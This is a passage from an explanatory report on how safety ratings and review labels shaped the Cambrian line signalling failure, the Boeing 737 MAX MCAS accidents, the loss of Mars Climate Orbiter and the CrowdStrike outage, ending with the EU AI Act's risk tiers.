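According to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*, IEC 61508 gives β values of 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment. Those ranges are meant for duplicated equipment, and applying them to GEST would have been too optimistic. When the Operation thread failed, β was 100%, because the thread did both jobs. Some other faults would have been visible (a broken data link would have set off an alarm), so the average β over all possible faults was lower. But Ansaldo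 could not show RAIB any documented analysis that had identified the danger from a single failed thread.

The reload may also have been much less reliable than in this example. At 10 or more restarts a year, the line had probably had at least 65 since March 2011, and one of them lost the restrictions. One failure is not enough to estimate a rate, but it would be unlikely if the rate were 1 in 10,000.

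### How the design passed review

European rules standardise a core set of signalling equipment so that trains and track systems from different suppliers can work together. GEST was outside that core, so the body that checked the Cambrian system against the rules did not have to examine in detail how GEST worked. Network Rail, which owns the line, approved GEST through its own review panel. The panel relied on safety documents prepared by Ansaldo and reviewed by an independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail.

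Under the written requirements, the screen had to show the actual state of the restrictions, but this information did not have to reach the screen by a different path from the one used to load the restrictions. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software specification, and their colleagues in Spain wrote the program. RAIB thought the team in Spain probably did not know that the paths had to be separate. The test meant to confirm that the screen was correct did not cover a failure inside the server.

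In the presentation *Investigating Software Failures*, RAIB inspector Brown (2021) warns that interactions between subsystems can unintentionally move a safety-critical function into one with lower integrity. This happened at every restart on the Cambrian line. The SIL 4 computer lost its temporary restrictions, and the signalling system's only copies were in the SIL 2 subsystem until the reload finished. Someone who looked only at normal running would have missed this, because the SIL 4 computer then held the data, as the specification required.

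Network Rail could have caught the problem, because the railway standards give the buyer a large role in setting safety requirements. But this was an early use of the technology in Britain, and RAIB concluded that Network Rail probably lacked the experience to examine the GEST requirements closely enough. Network Rail had brought in outside experts but had not asked them to review the GEST specifications critically.

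### Safety evidence from an unfinished French project

Railway standards provide for a generic product safety case, a document that shows that a reusable product meets a stated safety target and under what conditions. GEST did not have one. Ansaldo had adapted software from a Spanish high-speed line for use both in Wales and on the LGVEE, the high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg. The French railway, SNCF, had not asked for a product safety case. For Wales, Ansaldo relied on the French safety work and analysed what would be different on the Cambrian line.

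Lloyd's Register Rail, the assessor, raised a concern in its most serious category that it had not seen a full independent assessment of the French version of GEST. Ansaldo replied with SNCF's review of a document about the entire French signalling system. Five of the issues in that review concerned GEST, and all five had been resolved, so the assessor closed the concern. RAIB thought that if the assessor had pressed further or left the concern open, Network Rail's panel might have asked for more evidence.

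The French design was still changing after the Cambrian system came into full use in March 2011. Before the French system was first commissioned, Ansaldo changed its radio block centre so that temporary restrictions survived a restart. Hitachi dates that commissioning to December 2013 in its response to the investigation, which appears in Stewart (2020), *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a letter from the rail regulator to RAIB.

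On the French line, track maintenance staff managed the restrictions from a separate building, and the signallers had no GEST terminal. After every restart, the signallers would have had to ask the maintenance staff to check the restrictions and unlock the system. The change to permanent memory was meant to avoid this, and it also happened to remove the weakness that remained in Wales. Network Rail and its assessor did not know about the change. Ansaldo could have made the same change to the Cambrian system even after it entered service, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

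The French evidence therefore described an earlier design and a different way of working. Bearfield, Van Gulijk and Thomas (2022), in *Redefining rail systems verification and validation*, point out that European rules already allow an existing system to serve as a reference only if it has similar functions and interfaces and operates under similar conditions. They argue that a competent review would have noticed that different staff used GEST in France. They were promoting their own review method and already knew what had gone wrong, so they may be overconfident. But the difference in users was easy to discover, and asking about it could have led reviewers to the change in memory.

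RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, said more broadly that engineers may struggle to understand how a "black box" component of a digital system can fail, particularly if they bought it ready-made or took it from another application.

### The recommendations and the repair

RAIB made five recommendations. The first asked Network Rail to develop a mandatory procedure for buying safety-critical software, including what to do when a project relies on an already approved system. The rail industry's standards body, RSSB, issued a standard on this in September 2022, according to its *Client safety assurance of high integrity software-based systems for railway applications*. Stewart (2023), a later letter with the same title as the first, describes the standard as a collection of practices that projects should already have been following. This supports RAIB's view that the standards in force during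 the Cambrian project should have led Network Rail to spot the gaps.

In another recommendation, RAIB asked Hitachi to review its safety processes, including how it looks for missing separate data paths. Hitachi said it had strengthened its procedure for reusing approved products. RAIB also called for better sharing of lessons from software failures, for staff to preserve data after a failure, and for a technical solution that met SIL 4.

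Until that solution was ready, staff at Machynlleth needed a check that did not depend on the GEST screen. At first they entered every restriction by hand after a restart and sent out a test train. Later they restarted the system a second time and checked the restrictions with a separate data logger. The logger gave them the independent view of the data that the designers had wrongly assumed the GEST screen would provide.

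The permanent repair was essentially the change that Ansaldo had made in France years earlier. Since May 2022 the Cambrian radio block centre has kept temporary restrictions in memory that survives a restart. According to Stewart (2024), this brings their recovery up to SIL 4, and tests showed that the 2017 failure could not happen again. The repair works without raising GEST's safety label, because recovering the restrictions after a restart no longer depends on GEST and a visual check.

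Network Rail based its case for the new software mainly on an assessment that the developers had followed newer editions of the railway software standards that applied to the original system. It gave those tests less weight because testing cannot guarantee that software will always work.

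## The Boeing 737 MAX and a flight-control function rated too low

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in May 2017, had a new flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing expected pilots to stop MCAS quickly if it activated wrongly, much as the designers on the Cambrian line relied on signallers to notice a failed reload. It therefore gave that hazard the second-lowest of four ratings. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS acted on false sensor readings and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

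### What MCAS was for and how it worked

Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure trace the function's history in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing made the MAX by fitting larger, more efficient engines to its existing 737. The 737 sits low to the ground, so the engines had to be mounted further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The nose tended to pitch up further, and in one certification manoeuvre the control column became easier to pull as pilots drew it back. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, requires smooth handling in that manoeuvre. Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, then chose to correct the handling with software.

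MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant force on the column. MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack rose above a threshold. It then lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

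Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor was stuck at a high reading, lowering the nose did not bring the reading down. MCAS could then lower the nose repeatedly until the pilots extended the flaps or cut power to the stabiliser's motor.

### The two accidents

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX with one that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the motor, and they landed safely.

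The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement with the trim switches, but only partly for the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, and all 189 people on board died.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. After MCAS activated a second time, the crew apparently cut power to the stabilizer trim motor, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two short nose-up trim inputs, which suggests that the power was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down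 again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

### The four severity classes

Before regulators certify an airliner, its manufacturer works out how each function could fail and rates each failure by how severe its effect would be. Under this effect-based classification, more severe failures must be less probable.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Software level |
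|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Above 10⁻⁵ is acceptable | D |
| Major | Noticeably less control or redundancy, or much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹, and no single failure may cause it | A |

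Airlines had received about 250 MAX aircraft by November 2018. If each flew eight hours a day, the fleet would fly 730,000 hours a year. At the permitted rates, it could then have a catastrophic failure about once in 1,400 years, a hazardous one about once in 14 years, and a major one about seven times a year, which is tolerable only if crews almost always cope with major failures.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both accident investigations, reviewed Boeing's analysis. Boeing had rated uncommanded MCAS movement of the stabiliser in normal flight as a major hazard, even if the stabiliser moved as far as MCAS could drive it. Boeing then had to show that every system supporting MCAS met the requirements for that rating.

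A single sensor could meet the requirements for a major hazard. Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. That rate is just low enough for a major rating, but 100 times too high for a hazardous rating. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out the single-sensor design however reliable the sensor was, because one failure could cause the accident.

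Suppose the software compares two such sensors and switches MCAS off when they disagree. If their faults are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit for catastrophic failures. If 1% of faults have a common cause, such as ice on both sensors, the probability rises to about 10⁻⁷, which is still 100 times lower than with one sensor.

A stricter software level alone would probably have achieved less. It requires programmers to check more thoroughly that the code meets its requirements, but MCAS responded to a high reading as its requirements specified, and those requirements allowed it to rely on a single sensor.

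### How Boeing arrived at "major"

Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions, which it used for flight controls on all its models:

- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it with the normal controls.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve any extra force on the column by re-trimming or changing how they are flying.
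- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

The assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance, and the argument behind them was sensible. Pilots already trained for a "runaway stabiliser", a fault in which the motor keeps driving the stabiliser, and the remedy was to cut power to the motor. Boeing expected pilots to recognise an MCAS malfunction as a runaway and use the same procedure.

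Boeing tested this in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faults that could trigger MCAS, such as a bad sensor, because it wanted to measure how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause.

On the accident flights, a bad sensor not only caused MCAS to move the stabiliser but also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's, which brought up further alerts. The crews therefore had several apparent problems, with different checklists, before MCAS first acted. The stabiliser's movement was also unlike a continuous runaway, because it stopped when the pilots trimmed and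 started again five seconds later. The NTSB found that none of the crews on the two accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight responded as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing had an early sign that pilots' reaction time mattered. In November 2012, two test pilots faced a runaway stabiliser in a simulated steep turn. One reacted in about four seconds with his colleague's help, while the second took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. An engineer asked colleagues whether to rate the failure hazardous or to "step up to catastrophic", since some pilots might not recognise it quickly enough. Boeing kept the hazardous rating for that manoeuvre. It repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

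The test shows how sensitive such ratings are to pilots' reaction time. A difference of six seconds separated hazardous from catastrophic, and the permitted probability differs a hundredfold between those two ratings. The test does not show how long pilots would take in an ordinary climb, where Boeing's rating was major. Like the controllability class for cars, that rating was partly a forecast of how people would react. An international panel of aviation authorities, which the committee quotes, found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how fast pilots recognise and respond to a fault.

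### MCAS grows and keeps its rating

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and unusual manoeuvres. It activated only when the angle of attack and the G-force were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved a version that also worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. A tail surface has less effect in slower air, so it has to move further to lower the nose.

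Extending MCAS to low-speed stalls also removed a safeguard. These stalls do not involve high G-forces, so the version Boeing delivered no longer required high G-forces to activate. A false angle-of-attack reading was now enough to trigger MCAS in an ordinary climb after takeoff.

When Boeing reassessed the hazard, pilots flew the new version in a motion simulator and concluded that the classification had not changed. But the assessment still depended on the assumption that pilots would respond promptly and correctly. Under that assumption, the hazard remained only "major" even though the movement could be four times as large.

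Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activation and "deemed it no worse than single unintended MCAS activation", assuming that the pilot would fully undo each movement. But if a pilot undoes only 2 of every 2.5 degrees, each activation leaves the stabiliser another half a degree out. After ten activations it is 5 degrees out, twice as far as one activation could move it. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncountered activations. An independent expert board convened by the FAA also tried repeated activations, and its pilots needed considerable attention and constant use of the trim switches to control the aircraft (*Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX*, 2020).

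In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his trim inputs, another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a meeting that month decided against a redesign for this fault, partly because other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to it and MCAS was "small in comparison". On the accident flights, the reactions of those other systems made it harder for the crews to work out what was wrong.

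### The alert that did not work

The MAX was supposed to have an "AOA Disagree" alert, which appears when the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing sold the alert as standard equipment, but a software change in 2015 made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which fewer than 20% had. Boeing tested and accepted the change without noticing this effect.

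Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. An internal review concluded that the missing alert did not reduce safety. Boeing considered the alert supplementary information that required no specific action from pilots, because the airspeed and altitude alerts already indicated what to do. It therefore postponed the repair until a software update planned for 2020 with a new version of the aircraft. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and a manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 still described a working alert. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

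The FAA agreed that the alert was not necessary for safety, and an FAA review in February 2019 confirmed this, but the agency still required the alert to work because it was part of the approved design. The low rating is defensible if one considers only what a pilot must do in the next few seconds, but mechanics use alerts too. Throughout the flight before the Lion Air accident, the sensors' readings differed by about 20 degrees. A working alert would have pointed to the sensors, and the crew could have reported it to the mechanics in Jakarta. Indonesian investigators considered this one of the missed chances to find the bad sensor.

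The rating also affected how soon Boeing fixed the software. Boeing decided to speed up the work after the crash, and the FAA certified the corrected software on 25 February 2019, a little over three months after Boeing sent its supplier the new requirements.

### Weighing the explanations

The NTSB focused on the rating method. Boeing had used assumptions that the FAA allowed, and the FAA had not clearly told manufacturers how to account for several alerts at once. The NTSB was concerned that manufacturers had rated flight controls on other aircraft in the same way.

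The House Committee put more weight on what Boeing told its regulator. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that describing MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing trim system. About three hours after the 2016 redesign was approved, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. An FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

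Boeing replied that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, had described it as new, and had told regulators about the low-speed extension. FAA staff had also observed the expanded version in test flights. But the international panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension. The panel thought FAA specialists with all the details would probably have asked for a closer study, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots move with the column. The FAA had also delegated final approval of the main safety analyses to Boeing. Better disclosure would have given outsiders a chance to question the rating, though the FAA's own guidance might still have led them to accept it.

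The crew and maintenance explanation applies mostly to Lion Air. A repair company had returned the miscalibrated sensor to service, and the installation test in Denpasar did not catch the error. The captain of the flight to Jakarta reported the airspeed and altitude alerts, but not that the stick shaker had activated or that the crew had cut power to the motor. That crew saved the aircraft, which gives Boeing's assumption some support, but they had a third pilot to help them.

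The Ethiopian accident is harder to explain in this way. In November 2018, the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim, which shows that even pilots who have been told what to do might not act quickly enough.

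The single-sensor design was the most direct technical cause. The sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees on one aircraft and 59 on the other, so comparing them would very probably have prevented both accidents. An earlier MCAS on a US Air Force tanker used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the column. The MAX already had a second sensor, which Boeing could have used whatever the rating, but the "major" rating meant that nobody had to justify leaving it out. The rating was therefore probably a more important cause here than the safety classification was at Three Mile Island.

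Boeing's redesign compares the sensors' readings and allows only one activation each time the measured angle goes above the threshold. According to the FAA's advisory board, developers built the new software to Level A, the strictest level, after the revised safety analysis showed that more rigour was needed.

### What the FAA requires now

In 2019, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that a fault could cause whenever they assume that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop tools for testing such assumptions and to include the use of those tools in its regulations and guidance.

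*System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the FAA's main rule on the subject, effective 26 September 2024. The rule makes the criteria more consistent across aircraft systems, so that hazards are less likely to go unaddressed because of gaps between separate requirements. It also sets stricter requirements for latent failures, which go undetected when they occur. Manufacturers must limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures if either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The rule covers applications to certify new designs.

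The provision on latent failures would have done little about MCAS, because the sensor faults set off alerts as soon as the aircraft took off. The FAA lists the NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses. The most recent, from 2014, is that manufacturers should identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments for new technology. This is relevant to MCAS, but the list does not include the recommendations the NTSB made after the MAX accidents.

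The guidance that accompanies the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), covers pilot response more directly. It replaced a 1988 version and carries out a 2020 instruction from Congress, which told the FAA to put more emphasis on clearly documenting how systems can fail and how long pilots take to respond. It also has a chapter on changes to aircraft that the FAA has already certified. Manufacturers may still show compliance in another way. Regulators also apply the ban on catastrophic single failures only to failures that someone has rated catastrophic, and that rating can still depend on how quickly the manufacturer expects pilots to react.

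## Data files checked less strictly than code at Mars Climate Orbiter and CrowdStrike

Boeing's rating for MCAS depended on a doubtful forecast about pilots, but it started from an estimate of what a failure would do to the aircraft. Engineers sometimes skip that estimate and decide how strictly to check an item by what kind of item it is. They may examine a spacecraft's onboard software more closely than the ground software that processes its data, or test code for weeks and give the settings file it reads only a quick automatic check. These habits work as informal safety labels, and they can miss a hazard when a lightly checked item supplies data to something important. Two well-documented cases are NASA's loss of a Mars spacecraft in 1999 and the computer outage that the security company CrowdStrike caused in 2024.

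### Thruster data in the wrong units

Mars Climate Orbiter left Earth on 11 December 1998 to study the weather on Mars and relay signals from a lander. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California calculated its path. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes how data passed between the two teams.

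The orbiter used spinning flywheels to keep itself pointed in the right direction. Sunlight pressing on its solar panels made the wheels build up momentum, so the orbiter periodically fired small thrusters to remove it. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off its path. The orbiter sent data about the firing to Earth, where a program called SM_FORCES calculated the push and wrote it to a file that the navigators used in their model of the trajectory.

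The strength of such a push is measured as impulse, which is force multiplied by time. The file's specification required newton-seconds, the metric unit, but SM_FORCES wrote pound-seconds. A push of 1 pound-second equals 4.45 newton-seconds, but the file would list it as 1, and the navigation software would read that as 1 newton-second. Every firing recorded in the file was therefore 4.45 times as strong as the navigators' model assumed.

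Each error was tiny. The orbiter had a mass of 629 kg at launch, so a push of 1 pound-second would change its speed by 4.45 / 629, or about 0.0071 metres per second. The model would include only 1 / 629, or about 0.0016 metres per second. The difference of 0.0055 metres per second is only about 20 metres an hour, but it adds up to about 47 km over 100 days, ignoring gravity.

The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because the orbiter's solar panels were all on one side and sunlight kept turning it. Engineers had planned to cancel this effect by flipping the orbiter once a day but later dropped the plan, and the navigators did not hear about it.

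The navigators aimed for a closest approach of 226 km above Mars. In the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The board put the lowest survivable altitude at 80 km. On 23 September 1999 the orbiter's signal disappeared behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and NASA never regained contact. A later calculation with corrected thruster data gave a closest approach of 57 km.

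### Whether anyone had labelled the program mission-critical

NASA uses the label "mission-critical" for software that could cause a mission to fail. The orbiter carried no crew, but the label works like a safety label because it determines how closely people review the software.

In its second report, the board found that the project had not identified the mission criticality of "specific elements of the ground software" that affected the trajectory (NASA, 2000). It wrote that a rigorous definition of mission-critical software might have eliminated the root cause, because the thruster module would then have received "the appropriate level of review".

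The abstract of *Deficiencies in Mission Critical Software Development for Mars Climate Orbiter (1999)* (2000), a NASA lesson for later projects, indicates that such a review requires staff to take part in major design reviews, walkthroughs of mission-critical software and reviews of acceptance test results. It does not state which of these the thruster program missed.

The board wrote that end-to-end testing of the program "did not appear to be accomplished", and it could not tell whether anyone had independently verified the ground software. Easterbrook (2001), in a university lecture, was more definite, saying that the ground software was not considered mission-critical and so received less rigorous verification. That is plausible, but the board presented the link between the label and the missed error only as a possibility. It did not report that anyone had assessed the program and judged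 it non-critical. More likely, nobody assessed it, and it was treated as non-critical by default.

The file's early history supports the view that testing was inadequate. For the first four months of the flight, format errors and incorrect data about the orbiter's orientation made the file unusable, and the navigators relied on emails from the contractor to learn when the thrusters had fired. Testing the whole process before launch, from spacecraft data to navigation software, would probably have exposed those errors. Engineers then spent months repairing the file without noticing the wrong units.

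Software on the orbiter did the same calculation in the correct units. Flight software usually gets stricter checks, but the board did not compare how engineers had tested the two programs, so it is unclear whether stricter checks explain the difference. The orbiter also sent Earth its own figures for the changes in speed. The navigators did not know this until long after launch, and comparing the figures with their tracking data early on might have revealed the error.

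The orbiter could also have been saved without a stricter label on the file. Within a week of starting to use the repaired file in April 1999, the navigators saw signs that it understated the effect of the firings. They could not easily measure the error, because radio tracking showed only movement towards or away from Earth and most of the push was sideways. But they reported the discrepancy informally instead of through the project's problem-reporting system, and nobody resolved it in the five months before arrival. Their small team was running three missions at once. Shortly before arrival, staff discussed a manoeuvre to raise the orbiter's path, but they had not prepared for it and did not carry it out.

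A separate review, NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000), concluded that several checks had failed, including training, testing and communication. NASA's *Mission Assurance During Mars Climate Orbiter Operations (1999)* (2000) adds that JPL had no independent mission assurance for its work after launch. In *Lost In Translation* (2009), a NASA case study for its staff, JPL's Tom Gavin says the real problem was the failure "to look at it end-to-end and find it". The missing label probably mattered most before launch, when a reviewer could have compared the program's output with its specification in an afternoon. After April, the team had enough evidence to find the error however the program was labelled. The board still recommended a rigorous definition of mission-critical software that covers both ground and flight programs.

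### A file with 21 fields and a driver with 20 inputs

CrowdStrike distinguished between code and data. Its security product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon is a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect programs starting and files changing. The driver loads early during startup so that it can catch malicious software that also starts early.

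CrowdStrike updates Falcon by releasing new versions of the code and, between releases, sending out content files that describe suspicious behaviour for the code to look for. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says this content is "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". That is accurate, but Falcon's driver reads these files and acts on them inside the kernel.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the failure. In February 2024, the company released a version of Falcon that could detect attacks on named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition for the new content listed 21 fields, each of which could hold a condition to check against a value from the computer, but the driver's code supplied only 20 values.

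The mismatch did no harm for almost five months. The company's tests and the first content it released had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the driver never had to look up a 21st value. All 12 cases in one set of automated tests had a wildcard in that field.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file with a specific condition in the 21st field. The driver tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20, so it read whatever came next in memory and treated that as the address of a piece of text. The address was invalid. Windows can close an ordinary program that makes this mistake, but it stops the whole computer when a kernel driver does.

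A program called the Content Validator had checked the file and passed it. The validator compared the file with the definition that listed 21 fields, and engineers had written the content with a tool based on the same definition. That definition did not match the driver, so the engineers could create a faulty file and the validator could not detect the fault. This was a common-cause failure, much like the one on the Cambrian line, where one software thread both loaded the speed restrictions and checked them.

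CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, fewer than 1% of the total (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*). The affected devices included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed. Some downloaded the corrected file after a restart, but others crashed again before they could, and staff had to delete the bad file by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows to come back online.

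### Two routes into the same driver

Both code and content could crash the driver, but CrowdStrike checked them very differently.

| | Code | Content files |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Automated and manual tests of every release | A stress test when the type of content was new, then an automatic check of each file |
| Microsoft's certification tests | Every release | Only the files in use when a release was certified |
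| Release | CrowdStrike's own computers first, then early adopters, then everyone | All customers at once |
| Customers' choice | Could stay one or two versions behind | No comparable choice |

Customers who stayed a version behind as a precaution still received new content immediately, so their computers could crash too if they ran version 7.11 or later.

Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike senior vice president, told Congress in September 2024 that the company had not treated content updates as code because they were "strictly configuration information", The Record reported. CrowdStrike had based the label on what the files were. Under effect-based classification, the files would have needed the same label as the driver unless CrowdStrike could show that no file could crash the driver.

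But the stricter tests for code missed the defect too. The February release passed all of them, even though it contained both the mismatch and the missing check on the length of the list. Three of the six findings in CrowdStrike's analysis concern that code and its testing, and the other three concern how the company checked and released content. Better tests of the code could have prevented the crash, even with the lighter checks on content.

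Classifying the file as data instead of code mattered more for the scale of the outage. If CrowdStrike had first loaded the file on its own computers, as it did with code, those computers would probably have crashed and the company would not have sent the file to customers. Even releasing it first to 1% of the affected machines would have limited the damage to about 85,000 of them, if the company had noticed the crashes before continuing.

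### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike fixed the code first. The driver now supplies 21 values and checks that an entry exists before reading it, and an automatic test compares the number of values supplied with the number expected whenever developers build a new version. The company also corrected the validator and hired two outside firms to review its code.

CrowdStrike now tests every new piece of content and releases it in stages, pausing after each one to check for crashes and other problems. Customers can now choose when and where to install content updates. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the company "is no longer making a distinction" between code and content in testing. Meyers told Congress that he did not believe this was standard practice in the industry.

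Some members of Congress questioned whether content updates should reach the kernel. Meyers replied that security software needs kernel access to keep up with attackers, Government Technology reported. CrowdStrike says it moves functions out of the kernel as Windows allows, but that Windows cannot yet support a strong security product without a kernel driver. If the code that reads content files ran outside the kernel, a bad file would be more likely to crash only Falcon and leave the computer running.

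### The case for checking data less strictly

There is a reasonable argument for checking data less strictly than code. New code in the kernel can do almost anything to a computer, whereas a content file can only select from what the existing code already does. If that code handles every possible file safely, a bad file can do only limited harm. CrowdStrike designed the driver to cope with faulty content, but because of the missing check, it could not do so in every case. With that check in place, lighter checks on content are easier to defend than they were before the outage, though a badly written file could still make Falcon treat harmless programs as attacks.

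Data also causes serious failures in other fields. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023), which analyzes 55 aerospace software failures, lists configurable data as one of four origins of error and advises engineers to validate it before each use. An AI model's training data can also be hazardous because it shapes what the model does, even though it isn't code.

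CrowdStrike's main argument for lighter checks was speed. Attackers change their methods quickly, and a computer goes without that protection until it receives a description of the new attack. Meyers warned that customers who delay updates on critical systems take this risk.

An attack already under way could justify a shorter test. But CrowdStrike sent the July file to gather information about possible new attack techniques, using a feature it had released in February. A delay of a few hours would probably have done customers little harm. The file went out quickly because it was content, regardless of its urgency. Even an urgent file could go to a few test computers first. This one caused a crash the next time Windows notified the driver of named-pipe activity, so a short test would probably have caught the fault.

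The stricter checks do not seem to have stopped frequent updates. CrowdStrike was still releasing 10 to 12 updates a day in September 2024, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024). That count does not show how much later each update now reaches customers, and this delay is the drawback that the argument for speed depends on.

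## How the EU AI Act sorts AI systems by intended purpose

CrowdStrike decided how strictly to check a file based on whether it was code or data. The EU's AI Act, the most prominent law that sorts AI systems by risk, classifies them mainly by what they are for. This classification determines whether a system's provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must meet a long list of requirements or almost none. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and a July 2026 amendment rewrote one of its central definitions.

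### From banned to unregulated

The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. An AI system can be classed as "high-risk" in two ways, so a provider has five steps to work through.

| Step | What puts a system there | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | One of nine banned practices | Nobody may sell or use it for that practice | 2 February 2025 for eight, 2 December 2026 for the ninth |
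| High-risk, by product (Article 6(1)) | It is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party assessment | Full requirements, or those of the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk, by use (Article 6(2)) | Its use is on the list in Annex III | Full requirements | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | It talks to people or generates content, for example | People must be told | 2 August 2026 |
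| Everything else | Nothing above applies | Almost none | |

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mostly by use, and most of its first eight prohibitions name one, such as social scoring or emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth also takes account of a system's capabilities. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text of the amendment that added this prohibition. A provider breaks the ban if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. An image generator sold for making advertisements could therefore be illegal.

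The Act places its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on high-risk systems. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area the annex names particular uses, such as sorting job applications.

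When the Commission issued guidelines on the transparency duties, Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the duties are meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with AI. A high-risk system may have to meet these duties too.

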